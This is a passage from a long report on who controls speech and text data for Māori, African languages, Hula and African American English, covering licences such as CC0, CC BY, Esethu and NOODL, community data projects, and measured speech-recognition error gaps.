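The finished voice had a word error rate of 6.78%. For synthetic speech, researchers usually get this figure by having a recogniser or a listener write down what the voice says, so it measures how clear the words are, not how natural they sound. To test naturalness, the team played real and synthetic recordings to 68 fluent speakers and asked which was which. They were right 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The listeners included some of Katipa's relatives, a few of whom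 were also fooled.

Someone could also use a voice this convincing to make Katipa appear to say things she never said. Under ordinary intellectual property law, Katipa would own the voice, according to the IEEE Spectrum article. Keegan says that in Māori terms it belongs to the collective, as something Katipa inherited and must protect for her grandchildren. He has therefore not released the model. As of May 2026, he was talking with Katipa's three tribes, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, about how they might become its guardians in place of the university. Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Maori led sovereign AI* (2026) describes it as a template that other tribes could adapt.

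Part of the money came from Google, which attached no conditions and took no share of the result. Keegan used it to pay Katipa fairly. So some people who want Māori to control their own technology do accept the companies' help. Keegan objects to companies that take Māori speech and text without asking and then own what they make from it. Jones expects that Te Hiku will one day have to work with big technology companies to get te reo onto everyone's phone, and he wrote the data licence partly to prepare for that.

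Withholding data has not kept te reo out of the companies' products. By 2026 ChatGPT and Claude could fluently write the standard form of the language, which is used in schools and on national television. They learned it from text and audio that Māori communities and academics had produced and that the companies took without permission. Keegan wants separate language models for Maniapoto, Tūhoe and other tribes, each trained on the speech of the tribe that owns it. For these models, the tribes still have recordings that the companies lack.

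National tribal leaders are working on rules and storage for Māori data. Their data organisation, Te Kāhui Raraunga, has published AI safeguards. RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* reported its chair, Rāhui Papa, as saying at the time that the new AI tools could benefit the tribes if Māori helped to govern them. Mathieson's *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty* (June 2026) describes the organisation's plan for a storage network, independent of government systems, where Māori bodies can keep their own data.

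Few language communities can afford all this. The government awarded Papa Reo $13 million in 2019 for seven years from 2020, according to Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform*. Te Hiku bought its main computer at half price. The Waikato voice runs on a year of free hosting and computing power from Catalyst IT, a Wellington company, so even a tribe that owns a model outright can depend on someone else to keep it running.

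## African speech data: open to everyone, or on conditions

Te Hiku could turn companies away because it had its own archive, its own engineers and government money. Few African languages have the support of an institution like that, and the researchers who work on them have often released their data for anyone to use. They do this so that people who can't pay for a large speech collection, such as a student in Kampala, can still use one. Meta and Google can also download the data for free. Some of the same researchers now write approvingly of licences that would treat students and companies differently.

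### Translation systems built by volunteers

Masakhane, whose name means roughly "we build together" in isiZulu, is an online network of people who work on African languages. In 2020 nearly fifty members described how they had built machine translation systems for more than thirty of those languages. They had divided the work into writing texts, translating them, finding and cleaning data, training models and judging the results. Anyone could join. A member with no background in machine learning could open a shared notebook of code, add sentences from their own language and train a first model on free computing time. For about a third of the languages, people also judged the translations, since an automatic score can miss mistakes that a speaker would notice at once.

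"Participatory" therefore meant that speakers could do the research, whereas earlier projects had often used them only as a source of data. It did not mean collective consent, since no body could have agreed on behalf of all Yoruba or Setswana speakers. The network put its models, data and code online for everyone. The members did not write most of the text, much of which came from translated Jehovah's Witness publications because little else existed in so many African languages.

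Vukosi Marivate, a computer scientist at the University of Pretoria and one of the 2020 authors, recalls in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (2026) that projects before Masakhane sometimes relied on one person to label all the data in a language. The essay argues that involving native speakers at every stage was a technical necessity as well as an ethical one. Later work supports this. Native speakers who reviewed FLORES, the set of translated sentences used to make the FLEURS speech test, found and corrected errors in Hausa, Northern Sotho, Xitsonga and isiZulu. Te Hiku had complained of a similar problem in Māori. By 2025 Masakhane had more than 3,000 members on the messaging service Slack, according to *The African Languages Lab* (Wang, Ajibola and colleagues, 2025).

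### What Common Voice volunteers give away

Masakhane's early work dealt with text. For speech, the best-known open collection is Common Voice, which Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, started in 2017. Huaman, Huaman and colleagues (2025), in *Quechua Speech Datasets in Common Voice*, explain how a language joins. Someone proposes it online, and volunteers translate at least a fifth of the website's text and collect sentences for people to read. Other volunteers record themselves reading the sentences, and a recording counts as valid once two more volunteers agree that it matches the text. Some languages also collect spontaneous speech, where people answer open questions and others transcribe the answers. Common Voice's first release had 1,368 hours in 19 languages, and version 22 had 33,815 hours in 137.

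Mozilla releases these recordings under CC0, a public-domain dedication written by Creative Commons, a non-profit that drafts standard licences. People who dedicate a recording give up copyright and related rights in it, as far as the law allows, and cannot take them back. Anyone may copy the recording, sell it or train a commercial model on it without naming the speaker, paying anyone or sharing what they make. Mozilla asks people who download the data to promise not to identify the speakers, but people who get a copy elsewhere have not made that promise.

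Huaman and colleagues added Puno Quechua, a language of southern Peru with about 474,000 speakers, to Common Voice. They gathered 2,065 sentences, and 14 people recorded 12 hours of speech. Internet access was expensive and some people had little experience with computers, so the team recommends offline recording campaigns as well. They support Common Voice but want communities to understand properly what CC0 means before anyone records. They also suggest looking into community licences and agreements to share benefits.

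In South Africa, volunteers have supplied very little speech data. In *Swivuriso*, Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues (2025) count a total of nine hours from 28 speakers for six South African languages in version 21 of Common Voice. Generous terms for users were not enough to attract many recordings, which is unsurprising when contributors must pay for their own internet connection and receive nothing for their time.

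Mozilla has since built a second platform, the Mozilla Data Collective, and moved the Common Voice downloads there in October 2025. *Vavanagi* (Olewale, Merx and Vylomova, 2026) describes the new platform's contributors as stewards who govern how others license and use their datasets. A community can therefore use the platform without accepting CC0. But a "contributor" here is whoever uploads a dataset, usually an organisation. Someone who read twenty sentences for Common Voice has already given up their rights in the recordings, and the new platform cannot restore those rights or recall old copies.

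Some projects that release data openly promise contributors more control than they can provide. Wang and colleagues describe All Voices, a phone app that collects translations and recordings in African languages. Users agree that their data may be used for research and model training and distributed openly, and they may withdraw consent at any time. If someone withdraws, the project can delete its own copy of their data and leave it out of the next release, but it cannot delete copies that others have already downloaded.

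### Three thousand hours from South Africa

African Next Voices is a much larger effort, and its South African part pays its speakers. Maseno University in Kenya, the University of Pretoria and Data Science Nigeria lead the project, and the Gates Foundation supports it. The project aims to collect tens of thousands of hours of transcribed speech in up to twenty of Africa's most spoken languages, according to *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Meta, which also gave the project money.

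The South African part is called Swivuriso, a Xitsonga word for proverbs. It contains about 500 hours each of isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sesotho, Setswana and Xitsonga, and about 250 hours each of Tshivenda and isiNdebele. Earlier South African collections consisted of people reading aloud, so the organisers also wanted ordinary talk, especially about farming and health. For each language, a small team of speakers wrote at least 2,000 questions directly in that language. They learned to ask "What is your favourite fruit, and why?" because without the "why" people give one-word answers. The sentences for reading aloud came from sources such as a grain farmers' magazine, a government newspaper and translated manuals for goat keepers.

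People applied through online campaigns, community groups and universities. They took a short voice test, then had to show an identity document and pass a face check, which the organisers required to keep out fraudulent applications. Those who got through signed a consent contract and recorded at home, in sessions of no more than 20 minutes, until they had about an hour. In practice, the 104 Tshivenda speakers averaged well over two hours each. The only thing Marivate and colleagues say about pay is that it differed between languages to reflect the "engagement needs" of each, so readers can't tell how much speakers earned for an hour of recording.

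The speakers are also mostly young. About two thirds of the recordings come from people under 30, and fewer than one in two hundred from people aged 60 or over. The Sesotho, Setswana and isiNdebele recordings include nobody in that older group. This may matter little for a banking app's speech recogniser, but language learners like Te Hiku's would find few elders to imitate.

To protect the speakers, the organisers told them not to mention personal matters, replaced their names with random codes, and encrypted the identifying details and stored them separately. But to check identities, they had to handle documents and faces as well as voices, a more complete record of a person than Common Voice collects. The public files also contain an hour or more of high-quality audio from each speaker, with accurate transcripts. That is more than enough for voice cloning, in which software generates new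 speech that imitates a particular person.

The dataset comes with an ethical-use statement that prohibits voice cloning. However, its CC BY 4.0 licence lets anyone use the data for any purpose, including commercial ones, if they credit the makers and note any changes. A separate statement probably cannot withdraw a permission that the licence grants. Creative Commons licences do not cover a speaker's own privacy rights, so someone whose voice appeared in an advertisement might still have a case under privacy law, but they would have to find out about the advertisement and pay a lawyer.

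Marivate and colleagues concede much of this. They chose CC BY for openness, but write that the choice "underscores the shortcomings of standard licenses" for African data. They think people who publish a dataset should now explain how they will treat the community fairly, as well as naming an open licence.

### What the recordings improved

The recordings did make recognisers better. Marivate and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's Whisper on Setswana before any extra training, and its word error rate was 223% because it added many words that nobody had spoken. After fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller, specific dataset, the rate fell to 13%. For Xitsonga, it fell from 190% to 12%.

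A second experiment tested whether the gain depended on this dataset. The team fine-tuned one copy of the model on Swivuriso and another on NCHLT, an older South African collection of read sentences. The NCHLT copy got 14% of words wrong on NCHLT recordings but 71% wrong on Swivuriso. The Swivuriso copy got 24% wrong on Swivuriso and 29% on NCHLT. A recogniser trained on people talking at home apparently also works on read speech, but one trained only on read speech is of little use on other recordings.

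More hours of recordings lowered the error rate, but by less and less. For isiXhosa, it fell from 39.6% with 50 hours to 26.1% with 150 and 24.2% with 250. Results for Tshivenda stopped improving after 150 hours. Communities deciding how much to record may therefore get most of the benefit from a collection much smaller than a funder would like.

Some of the reported errors are correct transcriptions. In one case, a speaker was reading a sentence partly in English and translated it into isiZulu. The model transcribed what the speaker said, but it was counted as an error. Other errors may barely affect the score. Yoruba uses pitch to tell words apart, and isiXhosa and isiZulu have click consonants. Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026), in *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, point out that a dropped click or a wrong tone can change a word's meaning. They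 want developers to report tone and click errors separately and to let speakers judge how serious they are.

### How the recordings reached Meta

Suppose a woman in Limpopo, in northern South Africa, answers a question about maize in Tshivenda. A reviewer listens to her recording, a second person transcribes it, and a university puts both on a public website, where anyone can download them. Meta added 7,200 hours of speech in 13 languages from African Next Voices to the training data for Omnilingual ASR, a family of speech recognisers for more than 1,600 languages released in November 2025. It also used version 22 of Common Voice. Because the licences were open, Meta did not need to negotiate with the speakers.

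Before training, the engineers cut long recordings into pieces of between 2 and 50 seconds and matched each piece to its text. They then had to stop the big languages from swamping the small ones, and they did so by adjusting how often the model would hear each language:

p ∝ (n / N)^β

Here n is the number of hours in a language, N the number in the whole collection, and p the chance that the next example comes from that language. If β is 1, a language with sixteen times as much data as another comes up sixteen times as often. Meta set β at 0.25, so the language with more data comes up only twice as often. Meta also made a similar adjustment between collections. In a trial with one of the smaller models, the two changes reduced the character error rate, which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words, from 26.4% to 23.1% for languages with less than ten hours of data. Results for languages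 with plenty of data also improved slightly. A company can therefore give small groups more weight in training, but it can't make up for recordings that don't exist.

Keren and colleagues do not report how much the African Next Voices data improved the finished model, but they do provide indirect evidence. Languages with more than 50 hours of training data had a mean character error rate of about 3%, compared with 18% for those with less than ten hours. The languages in African Next Voices have, on average, many times more than 50 hours. In the family that includes isiZulu, Yoruba and Swahili, the largest model had a character error rate of 10% or less for 280 of 389 languages. Many of the test recordings for these languages are clean readings of religious texts by a few speakers, so error rates would probably be higher in a noisy clinic.

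Keren and colleagues did test the value of some other new recordings, which Meta had commissioned or helped Common Voice to collect, by training one model without them and one with them. For languages already covered by the other training data, the new recordings cut the character error rate from 39.5% to 11.5%. The test used speech from the same noisy, unrehearsed recordings, which favours the model trained on similar ones, but a drop of that size suggests that natural speech from ordinary people is very valuable to a company.

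The same happened with Puno Quechua. Meta trained on 9.9 hours of speech, presumably mostly the Common Voice recordings that Huaman and colleagues had helped to organise. The largest model got 1.3% of letters wrong, and a far smaller one that Meta fine-tuned for the language alone got 1.7% wrong. The test was easy, because it used a dozen or so volunteers reading prepared sentences, but the people who gave away their recordings can now download a working speech recogniser for their own language.

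Meta's speech models are the best argument for the open route. Meta used other people's data but also released its models, the smallest of which can run on cheap devices. Keren and colleagues report that health workers in Nigeria already use the system to transcribe Hausa in community clinics, although they give no figures on whether care has improved. They also acknowledge that the same tools could be used for surveillance. African companies such as Lelapa AI, which Marivate co-founded, can also build on the openly released recordings. The woman in Limpopo gets only her pay for recording and, if she owns a suitable phone, the use of the result.

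### Licences that ask for something back

According to Keren and colleagues, Meta's community partners want large companies to put money back into open language data as well as use it. CC BY does not require this, but two African licences try to. The Esethu framework pairs a licence with a plan for spending the income. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) sets different terms for users in different parts of the world. Marivate and colleagues describe both as part of a move towards stewardship, which also includes Te Hiku's Kaitiakitanga licence.

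| Terms | Who may use the data | Who pays | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC0 | Anyone | Nobody | Nothing |
| CC BY 4.0 | Anyone who gives credit | Nobody | Credit to the makers |
| Esethu | Users who accept the licence | Buyers of a licence | Money for more data and local jobs |
| NOODL | Users in Africa and other developing countries on one set of terms, everyone else on another | Outside users may owe a share of the benefit | Agreed benefits, and adaptations shared within the region |

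CC BY offers recordings on the same terms to a lecturer in Accra, the founder of a small company in Nairobi and an engineer at a company in California. NOODL, like Te Hiku's licence, is based on the view that equal treatment favours the engineer. It lets the dataset's owners ask the Californian company for something in return. The lecturer and the founder get the terms meant for Africa, but if they improve the data they must share the improved version in the region.

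Esethu is distinctive because the fees pay for new recordings and for local people to do the work, which could keep a collection growing after a grant runs out. Unlike a royalty, this would benefit a person whose voice is already in the dataset only if the project hired them again or the larger dataset led to something they could use. Esethu therefore returns money to the community more clearly than to the speakers.

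It is still unclear how well these licences work in practice. Marivate and colleagues write approvingly of both, but they don't report any money raised by either licence or any case of enforcement. The only Esethu dataset in their survey of South African speech data has nine hours of speech, read aloud in one language by eight speakers. Swivuriso has more than three hundred times as much. That project chose CC BY, even though Chijioke Okorie, the legal scholar whose publications set out NOODL, is one of Swivuriso's authors.

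### The case against conditions

Defenders of open licences worry first that restrictions will hurt African researchers themselves. Marivate and colleagues note that restricted datasets are hard to obtain for many researchers, particularly in poorer countries. A lecturer who has to write to a committee may give up, while a company can have its legal department handle the request. NOODL partly addresses this by giving African users their own terms, but they still have to read and accept them. Restrictions also make datasets harder to combine. Omnilingual ASR draws on dozens of collections, and if each had its own rules about money and sharing, a small team might spend longer getting permissions than training a model.

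The arrangements also take time to set up. Marivate, who favours data sovereignty, accepts that fair licensing needs trust and that building trust limits how fast a project can grow. Speech recognition exists for at least 150 of Africa's 2,144 languages, but perhaps not many more. Speakers of the others may reasonably prefer imperfect terms now to better ones in ten years.

The data's owners would have the same difficulty detecting breaches that Te Hiku has. A licence that depends on location would be harder still to enforce, because a Californian company could open an office in Nairobi or obtain the data from a partner there. The owners would then have to show that the real user was somewhere else, which a university with no budget for litigation is unlikely to attempt.

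The warning that conditions will keep a language out of products is harder to assess. A company with a free alternative may well ignore a dataset that costs money, but Meta does pay for speech when it has to. Keren and colleagues list both commercially licensed and free datasets in their training material. Meta also commissioned 3,350 hours of new recordings in 348 languages, for which local organisations recruited and paid the speakers. A fee is an ordinary business cost for a company of that size, so a modest one would probably not drive it away.

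The same commissioning programme shows that a licence may have little power. Meta planned to record ten native speakers of each language for an hour each. As with Lionbridge's offer for Māori speech, a licence on a community's archive does not prevent this. Keren and colleagues say they saw no sign that people felt pressured by the money, but acknowledge that it could happen. Conditions best protect collections that would be expensive to replace, such as 500 hours of transcribed isiZulu conversation, or impossible to replace, such as Te Hiku's tapes of people who have died. They offer less protection for ten hours of answers to general questions, which could be recorded again without great expense.

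### A prize pool in Papua New Guinea

Hula is a language of Papua New Guinea's Central Province with about 10,000 speakers, far fewer than any language in Swivuriso. Its speakers have found another way to collect data. The community already had a large WhatsApp group with sections for canoe racing, church, history and language. In the language section, people were discussing how slow it was to translate the Bible and wondered whether AI might speed it up. One member, who had technical skills but was not a web developer, used AI coding tools to build a website called Vavanagi, where people translate English sentences into Hula and can record themselves saying them.

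The administrators of the WhatsApp section review the translations and send doubtful ones back with a comment instead of rejecting them. Seventy-seven translators and four reviewers have produced more than 12,000 sentence pairs, and 91% of the sentences passed review with their first translation. The first batch of 2,000 took two weeks. The technology cost less than 20 US dollars in total.

Most of the translators live in the village. Members who have moved to town use Hula less but have more money to spare, and they each put between 10 and 100 kina into a pool that pays translators 0.10 kina a sentence. At that rate the whole collection would have cost about 1,200 kina, or a few hundred US dollars. The pay is too small to support anyone, but Olewale and colleagues state both the rate and the source of the money. Swivuriso does not do the same for its wages, nor does Esethu for its fees.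 The money also comes from other Hula people, so paying translators does not depend on catching foreign companies that break a licence.

Olewale and colleagues compare projects by who started the work, who designed it, who runs it from day to day and who controls the data. Their scale has five levels, from a project that only consults a community to one that the community starts and governs itself, and they put Vavanagi at the top. One of them built the platform, so they have a reason to rate it highly, but the description fits. The same criteria are useful for larger projects such as Swivuriso, which differs from Vavanagi in ways that calling both "community-based" would hide. Speakers of the seven languages wrote Swivuriso's questions and checked its recordings, but a university chose the licence and outside donors supplied the money.

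Vavanagi also has weaknesses. A single administrator can import and export the data, and the records are stored on Firebase, a Google cloud service. The project has not yet trained a translation system or a speech recogniser, so nobody knows whether 12,000 short sentences will be enough. Elders who seldom write Hula still find it hard to take part, so the team plans to let them speak their answers while younger members type. The translations already show the spread of borrowed words such as *ketolo* for "kettle", which the reviewers connect with village teenagers talking to each other in Tok Pisin, Papua New Guinea's main common language.

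### Data commons

A group as close-knit as the Hula can settle most questions on WhatsApp. Larger or more scattered communities need a formal way to decide, and several international bodies now recommend a data commons, a shared arrangement through which a community sets the conditions for access to its data and manages how others use it. The community can use an open licence for one collection, charge for another and keep a third private. The GovLab, an American research centre, presented the idea as a middle path towards self-determination over data at a webinar whose speakers included Chantal Kamgne of EngageAfricaNLP. Portulans Institute's *Introducing the Malawi Voice Data Commons* (2026) presents an early example for speech and links it to better data for humanitarian work.

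UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, took up the idea with The GovLab and Microsoft. They met Indigenous leaders, researchers, funders and companies in New York on 22 September 2026, and UNESCO published its conclusions on 21 October. According to AIthropology Lab's summary, *Whose Knowledge?* (2026), the participants wanted Indigenous peoples to make decisions from the earliest stages of a system's design, whereas many projects only include them in the data. The lab also stresses that the meeting created no binding rules, and that a technology company helped convene a discussion about the terms on which companies may use other people's languages.

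The GovLab's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons* announced the practical part, a training programme that will give five or six Indigenous-led projects six months of online teaching and mentoring. Indigenous data experts assess the applications. In the application form, Open Data Policy Lab's *New Commons Incubator for Indigenous Languages and Cultures*, the partners promise not to collect, store or use data about Indigenous communities, which deals with the most obvious suspicion about Microsoft's part. Money is a larger worry, because a commons will have to pay for staff and storage long after the six months are over, and UNESCO itself says that such projects need sustained support.

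## African American English: a dataset paid for by Google and owned by Howard University

Google paid for a collection of African American English (AAE) speech at Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, DC. Project Elevate Black Voices recorded 600 hours from people in 32 states. Howard owns the recordings and decides who else may use them, while Google has a licence to use them in its products. This arrangement falls between Te Hiku's refusals and Swivuriso's open licence. AAE speakers live in a rich country and speak a variety of its main language, but speech recognition systems have transcribed their speech inaccurately for years.

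### How large the gap is

In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for the Black speakers and 19% for the white ones. Washingtonian magazine reports gaps of 22 percentage points for Apple, 15 for Amazon and 12 for Google. To control for differences in word choice, the researchers also compared Black and white speakers saying identical short phrases. The error rate was still about twice as high for the Black speakers, which suggests that the software had trouble mainly with pronunciation.

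The Black speakers' interviews came from a public archive, the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), and the white speakers' came from elsewhere. Differences in microphones or rooms could therefore explain part of the gap. In 2024 Changye Li, Trevor Cohen and Serguei Pakhomov found that recording quality varied between the towns in CORAAL and noticeably affected the accuracy of OpenAI's Whisper. They also found real differences between dialects, so better recording would probably narrow the gap but not close it.

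*Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* (2024) tested four newer models that first learn from audio without transcripts. They still did worse on AAE, especially in utterances with more of its features, even after statistical matching made the Black and mainstream speakers more comparable.

*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 speech recognisers released between 2021 and 2025. It used second-language, British and Irish accents, so its results apply to AAE only by analogy. In six of eight datasets, the gap between the standard accent and the one the software handled worst showed no reliable decline, although many developers expect such gaps to shrink as models grow. Some accents fared far worse with a newer system than with an older one. The companies may not have noticed, because only 12 of the 61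 English tests in their technical reports used data chosen with accents in mind.

### Which features cause the errors

An engineer can learn little about what to record from a group's average error rate. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, measured two features separately. One is the null copula, the regular omission of "is" or "are" in sentences such as "she happy". AAE allows this only where mainstream English allows a contraction such as "she's". The other is consonant cluster reduction, in which "test" sounds like "tes'", and which many other varieties of English share.

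They tested five freely available recognisers on 10,036 utterances by 223 speakers from CORAAL. When a speaker left out "is" or "are", the word error rate was 9.7 to 13.6 points higher, depending on the system. Reduced consonants raised it by at most about three points, and for four of the five systems that effect disappeared once the analysis counted each utterance only once. But reduction did make the software more likely to get the affected word wrong. When an utterance had both features, their effects added up, though the data could not rule out a moderate interaction.

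Software that "corrects" a speaker's grammar can produce errors of the first kind. A girl in Washington, interviewed in the late 1960s, said "They almost alike". If a recogniser writes "they are almost alike", it has added one word to her three, an error rate of 33%. A reader would still understand the sentence, but the transcript would no longer record how she spoke. Other errors change the meaning. In AAE, "be" can mark something that happens regularly, and Mojarad and Tang cite earlier work in which "be comin'" might turn into "became", which would make a habit look like a single past event.

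The result for consonants is less certain than the one for missing verbs. People checked the missing verbs by hand, but software labelled whether each speaker had reduced a consonant cluster. On a sample of 2,714 words, two human annotators agreed only 60% of the time. The software agreed with one of them 64% of the time and with the other 41%. So many wrong labels would make a real difference look smaller, so the true effect may be larger. The recognisers were also small or old by the standards of 2026. The best of them, the smallest English version of Whisper, got 28.5% of words wrong. Larger or better-trained versions of the other models made fewer errors overall, but the effect of the two features did not consistently shrink.

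Recordings of Black Americans reading standard sentences would therefore be of limited use, because the printed text supplies the "is" that speakers might otherwise leave out. The recogniser needs recordings of people talking as they would at home, which a company has particular difficulty getting from its own customers.

### Why Google needed Howard

Google's voice products already receive speech from a great many Black users. But in *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices* (2023), Courtney Heldreth, a researcher at Google, explains that users had learned to avoid AAE when they spoke to a device because of the products' errors. The recordings therefore contained little natural speech that Google could use to correct those errors. Google's privacy rules also limited what its engineers could do with customers' recordings.

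Google had tried to get around the shortage with software. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) describes a classifier that uses the sound of an utterance to predict whether it is in AAE. Google used it to pick out likely AAE from a large store of untranscribed recordings, then trained a recogniser on the selection. This reduced the gap between AAE and mainstream English by about 38.5%, enough to shrink a ten-point gap to about six points, which is impressive for a method that needed no new recordings. But someone could also use such a classifier to identify Black speakers and treat them differently, and the people whose speech it sorted had no say in that.

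According to Heldreth, third-party companies had collected speech from underrepresented groups in the past, often without knowing much about the culture. She and Gloria Washington, a computer scientist at Howard, came up with a different approach, which their institutions announced in September 2023. Google would provide money and recording infrastructure, do user research and obtain a licence for commercial use. Howard would recruit participants, manage the outside contractors, coordinate with other historically Black colleges and universities (HBCUs) and look after the data.

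### From a public event to three weeks of recording

The team began with events in several cities. Black panellists who lived and worked there led discussions about Black culture, technology and the spread of AI. Lucretia Williams, who led the project at Howard, wanted people to feel able to ask uncomfortable questions about data privacy. According to Howard University, which released the dataset in June 2025, the team introduced the recording project and invited people to sign up only at the end of each event.

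More than 530 people spent three weeks answering questions such as "What are your hobbies?" Each could earn up to $599, just under the $600 at which American payers then had to report such income to the tax authorities. The 600 hours average just over one hour per person, about the same amount that speakers were asked to contribute to Swivuriso. The Howard team published its maximum payment, which the Swivuriso team did not do.

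A Black-owned company transcribed the recordings. Transcribing in standard spelling and grammar would have erased the features that speech recognisers get wrong, so the team planned guides to help transcribers with the differences. David Green, a Howard scholar of rhetoric and writing, helped identify and categorise the dialects' features. He told Heldreth that AAE belongs to a community and that people do not always want to share it, at least consciously. Many speakers keep AAE for family and friends, so a successful collection must contain speech they would not normally use with a company.

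The team presented a case study of the project, *Centering Black Voices*, at the 2025 CHI conference on human-computer interaction in Yokohama, according to Howard University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. In *AI and HU*, an article in Howard's alumni magazine, Williams told Flannery that researchers should pay participants, listen to their concerns about technology at the start and keep them informed afterwards. The Howard team sent participants a newsletter once the dataset was complete. Williams said that in-person events were meant to keep people from concluding that "you're just taking our data".

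This is a much better basis for individual consent than a notice on a website. People could question a member of the team before they agreed, and Google had announced its commercial interest before the collection began. However, people who attend an evening about AI and then record themselves for three weeks may be more interested in technology, or more trusting, than their neighbours, which would make the data less representative. Howard's release gives the number of states represented, but not the number of hours from each or the ages of the speakers. A recogniser trained on the data could therefore improve for young people in cities while still failing older speakers in rural Mississippi.

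### Who may use the recordings

Howard decides who can use the dataset. Researchers at HBCUs can apply to use it for specific projects. The university will consider researchers elsewhere later, with preference for those whose work fits its values. In January 2026 its AI institute still described HBCU teams as having "first access", and Howard does not appear to have opened the dataset more widely since.

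The restriction favours institutions that have long had less money for research. A student at Howard or Spelman can work with recordings that a Stanford professor cannot get. The restriction also keeps the recordings away from anyone who wants to clone voices or build a dialect detector. Chase Howard, a first-year student, told Howard University's student newspaper in an interview about the project that technology had always shut Black people out (The Hilltop, 2025).

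But the restriction also gives Google an advantage. Apple had the largest gap in the 2020 test, and Black iPhone users gain nothing from a dataset Apple cannot use. Most Black researchers in the United States do not work at HBCUs, so they have to wait too. An open licence would have let all of Google's competitors use the recordings, but also the people Howard wants to keep out.

Google's rights are broad. Howard and Google's announcements do not mention any use that the licence forbids, or any way for Howard to end it. The contract may contain such terms, but the participants and the public cannot check. Howard's ownership matters for others who apply to use the recordings, but it may matter much less for Google, the one company certain to put them into a product.

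Howard also has a weaker claim to speak for a community than Te Hiku, which is owned by five tribes. Tens of millions of Black Americans have no common council, many of them do not speak AAE, and they did not elect Howard, a private university, to represent them. But it is hard to name an institution with a better claim, since Howard has taught Black students since 1867 and has scholars of the language on its staff. Its claim would be stronger if a board of participants had power over new licences.

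In *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers*, Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues (2025) reviewed 44 papers on fairness in speech technology, mainly for AAE speakers. Thirty-one came from machine learning and language processing, 11 from research on how people use computers and two from linguistics. Much of this work was about measuring or reducing errors, and little of it dealt with who should control the systems and the data.

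Neither Howard nor Google appears to have published evidence that the recordings have reduced errors. A straightforward test would be to train one recogniser with the recordings and one without, then compare them on AAE speakers who are in neither training set, preferably with separate results for features such as the null copula. Swivuriso published this kind of evidence along with its data. Google may have made such a comparison privately, but the participants need the result to judge whether their three weeks were worthwhile. Williams hopes to expand the collection to other dialects of the African diaspora in the United States, and future volunteers will reasonably ask what the first 600 hours achieved.

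### Text from Black Twitter

Researchers collecting written AAE usually did not ask anyone's permission. In 2016, Su Lin Blodgett, Lisa Green and Brendan O'Connor published a collection built from 59 million public tweets by 2.8 million people. They matched the tweets' location data with census figures on the racial make-up of each neighbourhood. A statistical model then learned which words were typical of Black neighbourhoods and used them to find tweets likely to be in AAE.

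The collection gave researchers far more written AAE than they could have got from volunteers, and some researchers used it in the speakers' interest. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Dan Jurafsky and Sharese King gave language models tweets in AAE and similar text in standard English, without mentioning race. The models linked the AAE writers with words like "lazy" and "stupid", matched them with less prestigious jobs and chose harsher outcomes for them in imaginary criminal trials. Developers had trained some of these models to avoid open racism, but this hidden prejudice remained. A company that controlled the only AAE text might have refused access for a study like this, which is a serious argument for leaving some data open.

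The writers, however, had agreed only to Twitter's terms. Some had written for a few hundred followers who would get the joke, and a quotation in a research paper can lead a stranger to the account. Shamika Klassen and Casey Fiesler interviewed Black Twitter users for their 2022 paper *"This Isn't Your Data, Friend"* and proposed good practice for such research. The users' feelings depended on what they had posted and who was studying it. They advised researchers to get to know the community first, learn enough of its culture to understand the posts, and be open about the project. Researchers can follow this advice when they study a few hundred posts, but with 59 million they can at most announce what they are doing, remove identifying details and let people opt out.

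A dataset made by the community it represents can also have unclear licence terms. Stanford PACS's *AAVE A Collection of AAVE* (2023) presents a free collection of song lyrics, books, leaders' words and social media posts, made "by AAVE speakers for AAVE speakers" (AAVE is another name for AAE). The makers describe its terms as an MIT licence for research purposes only, but the standard MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the material. The makers and a company that used the collection commercially could therefore disagree about whether the company had permission. Howard avoids this confusion by deciding on each application, which is slower and needs staff.

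Scraped text can also teach a model a distorted version of AAE. Nicholas Deas and colleagues reported in 2025 that AAE made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in the large public text collections they examined. Filters meant to remove low-quality text discarded AAE more often than mainstream English. In one widely used collection, the researchers judged that more than a quarter of the AAE texts might be inappropriate for a language model to imitate because they reinforced stereotypes. Collecting more of the same text would make a model better at producing this distorted AAE.

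### To be understood without being imitated

Black users have said fairly consistently that they want to talk to machines without changing how they speak. Christina Harrington and colleagues (2022) observed 30 low-income Black older adults asking a Google Home speaker health questions. The device often misunderstood them, and they rephrased their questions in a way the researchers compared to code-switching, the habit of moving out of AAE in white or official settings. Mojarad and Tang cite a 2021 study in which errors left African Americans feeling "othered" and convinced that the technology wasn't made for them. Williams had a similar but smaller problem when transcription software dropped the "-ed" from words in her interviews.

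Fewer people want a machine to talk like them. Jeffrey Basoah and colleagues (2025) asked 498 AAE speakers to answer questions using suggestions from a language model, written in either AAE or standard English. The participants relied more on the standard English version, trusted it more and preferred it. The quality of the AAE may partly explain this, since a model wrote it. But many speakers also see AAE as coming from shared experience, which software does not have, and they could find a more accurate imitation more objectionable.

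AAE speakers' reactions to chatbots that use AAE seem to depend on the medium. Sarah Finch and colleagues (2025) also had AAE speakers compare chatbots. The written AAE chatbots often did worse than the standard English ones, but spoken chatbots benefited from an African American voice and some AAE. A company therefore cannot assume that Black customers will either want or dislike a Black-sounding assistant. It would have to let them choose, and it should not switch to AAE merely because it detects a Black voice.

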